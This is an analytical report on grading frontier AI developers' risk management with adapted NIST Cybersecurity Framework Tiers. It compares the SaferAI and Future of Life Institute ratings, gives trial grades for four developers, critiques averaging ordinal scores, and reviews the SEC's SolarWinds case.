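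Enforcement is mostly impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot see who runs the model or withdraw it. Under a strict reading of the rubric, every such developer would stay at Tier 2 for management. It seems fairer to waive the enforcement condition if the developer shows before release that the model would stay below every threshold even if others removed its safeguards or trained it further. Otherwise, Tier 2 is appropriate.

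The CSF also assumes that an organisation suffers much of the harm from its own failures. When ransomware stops a pump factory, the factory loses money, so its owners have a reason to prevent such attacks. With a frontier model, people with no connection to its developer may suffer nearly all the harm.

The difference matters when a developer chooses its Tier by cost-benefit analysis, as NIST suggests. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The world's expected loss is $100 million a year. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A control that removed the risk for $40 million a year would be worth its cost to the public, but not to shareholders who count only their own losses.

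Executives at Tier 4, who weigh cybersecurity alongside financial risk, would probably spend more on security at the pump factory but might spend less at the developer in this example. The rubric partly addresses the problem by requiring thresholds for risks to the public, but a developer can still set them according to its own risk tolerance.

Dotan and colleagues tried to fill a similar gap. They noticed that NIST's Tiers do not highlight whether an organisation listens to the people its decisions affect, which matters for AI because its effects can reach whole societies. They added a measure called input diversity, which is high when a company takes advice from many kinds of people inside and outside it. Such consultation would make the public's losses harder to overlook, though it would not change what shareholders stand to gain or lose.

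### Earlier attempts to adapt such tools to AI

Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) looked for ways to build several layers of defence around frontier models, so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. They first considered nuclear power, where this idea is most prominent, but reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs, and operators can shut them down to a safe state. They judged cybersecurity a better model because, as with frontier AI, its systems change quickly, new weaknesses appear all the time, and determined opponents search for them.

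They described three approaches. A lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each phase of development, and a threat-based approach starts from attackers' methods. They recommended that developers begin with the third, a functional approach, which borrows the basic idea of the CSF's Functions. A developer lists the essential categories of safety and security work, links each to outcomes, and looks for gaps.

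To demonstrate this, Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Using functional and lifecycle analyses, they found room for further commitments on governance that supports a culture of risk management, pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. The rubric's decision-maker and its requirement to learn from incidents fall in these areas.

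A list of functions helps an assessor notice that a developer has no plan for incidents, but it doesn't show how reliably the developer carries out the plans it has, which is what a Tier is for. Ee and colleagues acknowledged that a functional approach can make it difficult to set priorities and to tell whether the listed activities cover the threats. The rubric has the same weakness, since a developer could meet every condition with controls for the wrong danger.

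A developer could also meet these criteria with controls that all fail together. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. Two misuse filters trained on the same examples might likewise miss the same attack. Ee and colleagues recommended several independent measures for each high-priority category of work. If a developer has tested its filters, an assessor should therefore ask whether it tested them all against the same attack.

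They considered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) the best starting point for the functional approach. The AI RMF, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on the risks of AI to people, organisations and society. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what an AI system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests for those effects, and under Manage, it decides how to respond. Like the CSF, the AI RMF divides its functions into categories and subcategories, which include fairness and privacy as well as safety. NIST is now revising it under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

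The AI RMF fits frontier developers better than the CSF in one important respect, because its central concern is harm to outsiders. One subcategory, for example, covers the risks that remain for buyers and users after a developer has done what it can. But the AI RMF has no counterpart to the Tiers. Dotan and colleagues point out that it is not intended to guide organisations from weak practice to strong, or to evaluate how closely they follow its recommendations.

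Dotan and colleagues built a maturity model to fill that gap. It consists of 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". An evaluator rates each statement or topic low, medium or high on coverage, robustness and input diversity. Coverage is the share of the AI RMF's recommended activities that the company carries out. Robustness comes from NIST's Tiers, which they condensed into six ideals: risk work should be regular, systematic, well resourced and adaptive, trained people should do it, and the main parts of the business should take part.

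The ratings combine into a score from 1 to 5. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. The score is 1 for a total of 3 points, 2 for 4 or 5 points, 3 for 6 or 7, 4 for 8, and 5 for 9. A company with high coverage and high input diversity but low robustness has 7 points and scores 3, the same as a company with three medium ratings. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell that the first company does its risk work haphazardly, which is the main thing a Tier should show.

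As an illustration, Dotan and colleagues applied the model to "Our approach to AI safety", a text of about 1,200 words that OpenAI published in April 2023. They used no other evidence and scored only the topic of measuring risk. The text rated low on coverage, robustness and input diversity, so it scored 1. A longer document from Duolingo, the language-learning company, rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, and scored 3.

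OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. This did not help the company's robustness rating, because it did not explain how it measured accuracy or whether it did so regularly. That makes sense for a grade that covers process. But the illustration is more a rating of a short public text than of a company. Dotan and colleagues thought OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which came out eight months later, suggested that the company planned highly robust work, though only on catastrophic risk. The rubric covers only severe risks, so a developer could do well on it and still neglect fairness or copyright.

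Dotan and colleagues expected evaluators using their model to differ widely in what they counted as evidence. They also acknowledged that the model is "strongly process-oriented" and does not evaluate whether a company's efforts succeed, so a company might learn to score well while its systems continued to do harm. They defended this choice partly on the grounds that ideas such as fairness vary with context and companies need room to define them. That defence is weaker for the dangers in a safety framework, because hardly anyone disputes that an AI model should not help build a biological weapon.

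One of their criticisms of other maturity models also applies to the rubric. Many such models assume that a company writes a policy before putting it into practice. A startup told them that it had processes for AI ethics but no company-wide policy, and it worried that evaluators would overlook its work. A small frontier developer with careful habits and few documents would also get a low governance grade. That might be unfair to a startup that sells a scheduling tool, but a company with enough money to train a frontier model can also document who decides whether to release it.

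Newer maturity models mostly grade companies that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) rather than those that train the underlying models. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, surveys several of them. One has five levels across twelve areas of governance, but its creator validated it only by simulation. Another takes its four levels from a US government model for network security. Experts have reviewed it, but no organisation has yet applied it. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, criticises such models for measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them without first establishing whether they are the right activities. The rubric is open to the same criticism.

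NIST has its own project on AI and the CSF, the Cyber AI Profile, which Megas and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It is a Community Profile, a set of CSF outcomes and priorities for organisations with a shared interest. This one is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, or might face attackers who use it. Its three areas are protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cybersecurity ("Defend") and defending against attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

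The draft does not use the Tiers to describe or grade organisations, and it omits them from its summary of the CSF and its advice on using the Profile. Instead, it proposes what organisations should do first, giving each of the CSF's 106 Subcategories a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each area. For instance, setting and maintaining a risk tolerance has priority 2 under Secure and Defend but priority 1 under Thwart, because new kinds of attack may require new limits.

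The Profile covers only cybersecurity. Under Thwart, a bank prepares for criminals who write malware with a chatbot. A frontier developer could follow the same advice, make its own offices extremely hard to attack, and still do nothing about the criminals who use its chatbot against the bank. The advice under Secure is more relevant, because it could help a developer write a Target Profile for protecting its model weights. NIST is also preparing detailed security controls for AI systems. Ee and colleagues called for a catalogue of controls in 2023, but they wanted it to cover safety as well.

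The Profile is still unfinished. NIST planned to release a fuller draft during 2026, after a public consultation that ended in January. It held a workshop that month and three online sessions in April and May. Workshop participants raised the stability of the Profile over time and the need for consistent AI terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). In November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", and the fuller draft had apparently not come out. The change from "AI" to "SI" in the name probably follows from a September executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

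## Grading real developers, and combining grades into one

Two organisations have already graded frontier developers on their own scales. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scores the text of developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade the companies themselves. Together they have collected much of the evidence an assessor needs to try out the rewritten Tiers. Both also combine many small judgements into one overall grade, which is harder to justify than it looks.

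### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study last revised in March 2026, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each domain.

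A framework scores between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 for never mentioning it, 10 for barely acknowledging it and 50 for covering it moderately well. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, which shows companies what they lack and lets sceptics dispute specific judgements.

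The criteria carry different weights and fall into four dimensions, which count equally towards the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would trigger a response.
- Risk treatment covers its controls and whether it checks that they work.
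- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it.

| Framework | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
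| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its peers. Such a company would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median, without inventing anything. The low scores therefore reflect both what companies chose to write and the limits of what anyone knows how to do. They also reflect the standard, since Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational one.

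Two details affect how far readers can rely on the ranking. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and the study discloses this. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which no longer applies because the company had issued five more versions by July 2026.

SaferAI's earlier rating, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, scored companies out of 5. Anything above 4 counted as strong risk management, and no company reached that. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had also proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators, each criterion graded from A to F, but did not apply them to any company. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell.

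To judge effectiveness, they wanted graders to look for a causal account of how the framework prevents harm, and for evidence that the account is true. This test is more demanding than SaferAI's, which credits a company for committing to a process even if the process is poor, but it is also harder to apply consistently. They suggested that experts could grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again, or that an auditor with access to confidential documents could do the grading. They gave all seven criteria equal weight, though they doubted that all seven mattered equally, and they worried that graders would struggle to tell six grades apart.

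### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern safety frameworks, while others concern things that no framework contains, such as a model's results on safety benchmarks, lawsuits over deaths, military contracts, the treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying on AI laws. The institute also surveyed all nine companies, and five replied.

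Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
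|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
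| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI rated Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute rated Meta well below it. The two organisations disagree mostly because they looked at different things.

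SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, and Meta's contains more than Google DeepMind's on some points. Meta wrote out scenarios that could lead to each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and described in more detail how it would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary" and lost marks for this.

The institute's reviewers looked at what the companies had done as well. For risk assessment, they gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. They also marked Meta down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Stelling and colleagues point to a third rating, AI Lab Watch, which also uses wider evidence. It gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

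The difference in scope is only part of the explanation. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers had more recent documents and their own views about what matters most. One reviewer, for instance, thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

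SaferAI's ranking of the two is also fragile. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6 per cent to 21.0. It seems best to treat the two frameworks as tied and Google DeepMind as having the better testing record.

### Four developers on the rewritten Tiers

None of these scores converts into a Tier. Anthropic's framework earned 49 per cent of the marks for governance. A company could get that score by half-meeting every criterion or by fully meeting half of them, but missing a single condition keeps a developer out of Tier 3. The two gradings are still useful, because an assessor can often tell from the reasons behind the scores whether a developer meets a particular condition.

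The grades below are a trial based on public evidence. They cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, which span most of the range in the institute's index.

**Anthropic** has an approved framework, so it is at least at Tier 2 for governance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and for automated research. A model would cross the automated research threshold if, for example, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The framework also covers internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company reviews a model before using it internally.

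Anthropic also has a named decision-maker. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave the company credit for that officer in 2026. It is less clear whether the policy has a threshold for cyberattacks. Lacking one would be a serious omission, because the institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document may fill the gap. Anthropic's governance grade is Tier 2, possibly Tier 3.

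For management, the evidence on triggers is good but old. Version 2.2 was the only framework in SaferAI's study that set the timing of tests by both the calendar and the computing power that goes into a model. The evidence that staff follow the framework is better than for the other three developers, because METR examined part of the August report with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

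This review counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because the company kept records good enough for outsiders to check and let them publish a disagreement. But the disagreement is about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the rest of a safety framework depends on that judgement. METR also reviewed only one section of one report and did not audit whether staff followed the whole policy. The management grade is therefore Tier 2, possibly Tier 3.

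Some of Anthropic's recent conduct looks like Tier 4. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system tested on its filters for biological weapons. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and deadline beforehand.

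Then, in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On the rewritten Tiers, the pause counts slightly against Tier 4, even though it sounds adaptive, because the controls were not ready in time. Pausing is still far better than releasing the models without those controls.

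Many people would object to any grade that makes Anthropic look careful. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement on the company's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, led the statement. The signatories mainly object to how much risk Anthropic takes, which a Tier does not measure. Someone could sign the statement and also accept that Anthropic manages risk more rigorously than its competitors.

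**Google DeepMind's** framework was the only one in SaferAI's study to cover all four domains the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. An update has since added more on internal use. But the framework doesn't name a decision-maker. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function", and the institute's reviewers were still criticising the lack of clear authority in 2026. Missing this one condition is enough to put Google DeepMind at Tier 2 for governance.

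Its management grade is less certain. The company got the same C+ as Anthropic for risk assessment, and METR lists the company's framework among those that specify when or how often to test. But the institute's reviewers found its model cards (the documents that accompany a release) less detailed than those of the two leaders, and noted that it had no formal audit. Nobody outside the company can say whether staff follow the framework as written, so the grade is Tier 2, possibly Tier 3.

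**xAI** is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. SaferAI considers the risk model in xAI's framework the best published in the industry. It describes five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. But the framework doesn't define who makes decisions, so xAI is at Tier 2 for governance.

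For management, an assessor has evidence of failure, not just a lack of evidence. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results. Staff did not follow the framework for that release, which rules out Tier 3. Tier 2 requires routine tests for dangerous capabilities, and the evidence for these is mixed. xAI does run some tests, but the institute's reviewers found no data on automated AI research and only weak attempts to draw out a model's full abilities. xAI is also missing from METR's list of companies that specify when they test. Its grade is Tier 1, possibly Tier 2.

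**DeepSeek.** The company is at Tier 1 in both columns, on public evidence only. It has published no framework and did not answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess in its testing. The institute briefed its reviewers on the Chinese laws and standards that shape what companies disclose, to avoid penalising Chinese companies for following different customs. DeepSeek may well test its models more than it has made public. If it gave an auditor access, its management grade could rise at once, but its governance grade would rise only if the auditor found an approved framework.

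| Developer | Governance | Management | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tier 2, possibly Tier 3 | Tier 2, possibly Tier 3 | A clear threshold for cyberattacks; an audit of whether staff follow the whole policy |
| Google DeepMind | Tier 2 | Tier 2, possibly Tier 3 | A named decision-maker; an audit |
| xAI | Tier 2 | Tier 1, possibly Tier 2 | A named decision-maker; test results with every release |
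| DeepSeek | Tier 1 (public evidence only) | Tier 1 (public evidence only) | A published framework; any record of regular tests |

Tier 2 is evidently a wide category. xAI, Google DeepMind and perhaps Anthropic all belong there for governance, although SaferAI scored their frameworks at 16, 11 and 49 per cent respectively. A developer can fall short of Tier 3 because it lacks one threshold or because it lacks nearly everything the tier requires. The grade alone doesn't show which, so readers also need the reasons for it.

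### Why averaging the Tiers does not work

Most readers will want one grade per developer, and the obvious way to get it is to average. Suppose an assessor grades two developers on each of the CSF's six Functions.

| | Govern | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Developer B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

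The averages are equal, but the companies are very different. Developer A plans well and is hard to break into. But if someone gets in and copies a model, A may not notice, and it has no settled way to respond. Developer B is decent at preventing attacks and mediocre at dealing with them.

The tie is an accident of numbering the Tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Tiers form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of items but not the distance between them. Tier 4 is above Tier 3, but nothing in NIST's descriptions makes that gap equal to the gap between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Any other rising numbers would keep the Tiers in the same order.

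| Numbers for Tiers 1 to 4 | Developer A's average | Developer B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

With the second set of numbers A wins easily, and with the third B does. Neither company has changed. To see why the result flips, write *t*₁ to *t*₄ for the numbers given to the four Tiers. A's average is (*t*₄ + *t*₁)/2 and B's is (*t*₃ + *t*₂)/2, so A leads exactly when

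*t*₄ − *t*₃ > *t*₂ − *t*₁.

A is the better company if the step from Repeatable to Adaptive is worth more than the step from Partial to Risk Informed. People can reasonably disagree about that. Those who think most disasters come from negligence will care most about getting companies out of Tier 1, while those who think new dangers will emerge too fast for any annual review will put more value on Tier 4. An assessor who averages the ordinary labels, 1 to 4, assumes that the two steps are equal, probably without noticing.

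The same problem arises even though the rubric has only two columns. A developer at Tier 3 for governance and Tier 1 for management averages 2, and so does a developer at Tier 2 for both. Scoring the four Tiers as 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead puts the first developer ahead, 2.5 to 2, while scoring them as 1, 5, 6 and 7 puts it behind, 3.5 to 5.

Averaging ranks is harmless when one company does at least as well as another in every domain and better in some, because it then comes out ahead whatever numbers stand for the grades and whatever weights the domains have. This is true at the top of the institute's table. By letter, Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI in all six domains, OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta.

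Lower down the index, Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, although Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are equal or better in every domain, with a D- against an F for governance. The institute averages the scores behind the letters, so Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in some domains where the two companies share a letter. The 0.01-point gap is too small to mean anything when the scores come from a handful of reviewers who each chose their own weights.

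SaferAI's percentages start from similar judgements, though they look more like measurements. A framework gets 10 per cent if it "barely" acknowledges a criterion and 25 per cent if it partly addresses it. Assigning different numbers to these categories, or using different weights, could easily reverse the order of two companies one point apart, but would be much less likely to reverse a ten-point lead.

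### The lowest grade as a summary

An assessor could instead report the lowest Tier among the six Functions. Developer A then gets Tier 1 and developer B gets Tier 2, and relabelling the Tiers can't change which is higher as long as their order stays the same. This method suits risks where a single weakness is enough to cause serious harm. A company that protects its systems well but can't detect intrusions is in trouble as soon as a thief gets in, because the thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. The method also prevents a company from making up for a neglected Function by improving one that is already good.

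Using the lowest grade as the overall grade discards most of the information. A developer with grades of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 gets the same result as one with six 1s. If the second developer raises five Functions to Tier 3, which might take years, its overall grade is still 1. One mistaken grade can also lower a developer's overall result. An "unknown" is even harder to handle, because the assessor has to either ignore it or let it determine the overall grade.

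The institute's index shows how much information can be lost by giving each company only its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Meta would tie with Mistral, although Meta did better in five of the six domains. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies, so the summary grade would always equal the existential safety grade, and 33 of the 37 indicators would have no effect on it.

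The Functions also may not be links in one chain, because strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Good backups can partly make up for weak defences against ransomware, because the organisation can restore its files. But backups can't take back instructions for making a pathogen that a model has already given to someone. For frontier developers, a low grade for Protect is therefore usually worse than a low grade for Recover, but the lowest-grade rule treats them alike.

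If an assessor must publish a single Tier, the lowest Tier among the Functions is easier to defend than the average, provided the assessor also names the Function that received it. With a grade like "Tier 1, because of Detect", the developer can see what to fix and others can see what to worry about.

### Whether governance is the easiest part to write down

Another problem with separate grades is that some parts of risk management may be easier to score well on than others. The imaginary company in SaferAI's study that copied every best practice would get 75 per cent for governance but only 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation.

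The figure of 28 per cent is almost certainly too low. It equals OpenAI's own score in that dimension, but other companies did better than OpenAI on some criteria. G42, for instance, scored 90 per cent for describing how secure its models must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI scored 10. A company that combined the best answers would therefore score higher than OpenAI. The overall figure of 51 per cent must be somewhat too low for the same reason. There is still a gap, however, because on several criteria for risk analysis no company scored above 10 per cent.

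Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how much is known about each area. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and auditors for decades, so an AI company can copy them. Nobody has an established method for deciding how much risk from a frontier model is tolerable, or for measuring whether a model is within that limit. If so, governance scores are low because companies have not adopted established practices, and risk analysis scores are low because many of the methods companies need have yet to be developed.

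A less charitable explanation is that governance is easy to put on paper. A company can create a committee by announcing it, but it can't honestly claim that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around its filters succeed unless it has measured this, and the next test may prove the claim wrong. No company in the study scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable standards like this for its misuse safeguards.

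Some of the scores support this explanation. Naver got 90 per cent for board oversight, and G42 got 90 per cent both for its management risk committee and for external audits. Neither is among the five companies that the study treats as leaders in capability. Companies outside those five got 24 of the best scores across all 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

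The median score for governance was only 20 per cent, and nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer. If governance were simply easy to write down, more companies would presumably have done so. Nine companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer described anyone who could challenge that decision, and seven scored 10 per cent or less for it. Companies seem to find it much easier to write down how executives will decide than who can challenge them.

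The governance column of the rewritten Tiers is open to the same criticism. It requires a developer to have thresholds, cover internal use and name a decision-maker, but the decision-maker can be the chief executive, and the thresholds can be as vague as "meaningful uplift". A determined legal department could probably get a company to Tier 3 for governance within a few months. Tier 3 for management would take longer, because the company would need dated test results for every model that met a trigger and evidence that staff had followed the rules. A high governance grade should therefore never compensate for a low management grade. A developer at Tier 3 for governance and Tier 1 for management has good rules but tests its models irregularly, and an overall "Tier 2" would hide the irregular testing.

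## What evidence a Tier rests on, and whether it predicts incidents

Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises that staff will attack the company's own misuse filters before every release. An assessor needs dated test records to find out whether staff keep that promise, and the results of a competent attack to find out whether the filters would stop a determined attacker. Most of the public evidence about frontier developers concerns promises. The trial grades for management were so uncertain because Tier 3 requires evidence that staff follow the framework, and outsiders rarely have any.

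### Commitments taken at face value

Stelling and colleagues based SaferAI's scores only on the companies' frameworks and took every commitment at face value. A company with careful staff can therefore score below a company with careless staff and a more detailed framework. They acknowledge this limit and write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

Their example of poor follow-through is the missing model card for xAI's Grok 4. They also report that an earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published the final framework, without those thresholds, in August. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a grader who read only the final framework would have no reason to raise the question.

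SaferAI doesn't score the quality of a process, so a developer can earn most of the marks for thresholds and audits even if it sets its capability thresholds so high that a dangerous model stays below them, or hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect this, the researchers would have needed internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

They defend their method by arguing that companies ought to publish these practices, so a low score means that the framework, read literally, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable way to score a document but a less satisfactory way to assign a Tier, because it misses thorough testing that a developer does but doesn't publish.

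### SolarWinds and its claim to follow the CSF

A lawsuit against SolarWinds shows how little an outsider can learn from a public claim about the CSF. SolarWinds is an American company that sells network management software to companies and government agencies. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to its Orion product, and nearly 18,000 customers downloaded them. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian, used the backdoor against roughly 100 of those customers. SolarWinds learned of the attack in December, about nine months after the backdoor went live, when a customer found the malicious code.

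SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website since before its 2018 stock market listing. In it, the company told customers that it followed the CSF and described its software development, network monitoring, passwords and access controls. Internally, it used the CSF to score itself from 0 to 5, but these scores were not NIST Tiers.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. Among many other allegations, the SEC said the company's claim to follow the CSF was false because SolarWinds had given itself low scores throughout.

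In a brief asking the court to dismiss the case, SolarWinds (2024) answered that following the CSF "does not require meeting any particular scores". The company also denied that its scores were low. It said they averaged 2.5 in 2018 and 3.0 in 2019, with a target of 3.3 for 2020, and that the SEC had picked out two 2s and a 1 from a single scorecard. The brief is one side's argument, but the two sets of numbers are compatible because scores that average 3.0 can include a 1.

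The scores also measured something narrower than security, which the brief described as how far the company had formal documentation and ways to enforce compliance. A 2 meant a consistent but somewhat reactive and undocumented approach, and a 3 meant a detailed, documented one. In August 2019 SolarWinds gave itself a 4 for penetration testing and a 2 for secure software development. The SEC cited the 2 as evidence that the company had no secure development process. SolarWinds replied that the 2 showed employees were following a process that the company had not fully written down.

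SolarWinds had the better argument on the narrow point about the CSF. The CSF is a tool for finding gaps, so an organisation that scores itself every year, finds some poor results and plans improvements is using it as NIST intended. Many customers who read that SolarWinds followed the CSF probably took this as a sign of good security. It was not, because an organisation can follow the CSF even when its scores are terrible.

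In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let it pursue claims about the Security Statement. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. American Banker's *SEC settles with SolarWinds and its CISO over 2020 breach* points out that the ruling therefore did not find Brown guilty. One allegation was that SolarWinds had not enforced its password rules on all its systems. In 2019 an outside researcher had found that the password for a server that distributed software updates was "solarwinds123".

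Lawyers differ on which of the SEC's claims the ruling allowed to proceed. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the SEC could pursue its claims about every challenged part of the Security Statement, including the part about the CSF, although the judge analysed only the parts about passwords and access controls. Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues write in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that only the claims about passwords and access controls went forward. Under either account, the court did not decide whether SolarWinds followed the CSF or whether its low scores made the statement misleading.

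In a 2025 joint statement with SolarWinds for the next stage of the case, the SEC acknowledged that the company had used the CSF during the period in question. It also accepted that SolarWinds had assigned access according to employees' roles, enforced password complexity and tested its products for vulnerabilities during development, according to Tannenbaum and colleagues. SolarWinds went further in its own summary and said the SEC now admitted that the company had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", as reported in MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

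The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped its remaining claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion, says it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case, and gives no verdict on the company's security. Tannenbaum and colleagues connect the dismissal to a change in enforcement priorities under the new administration. No court ruled on whether the Security Statement was true.

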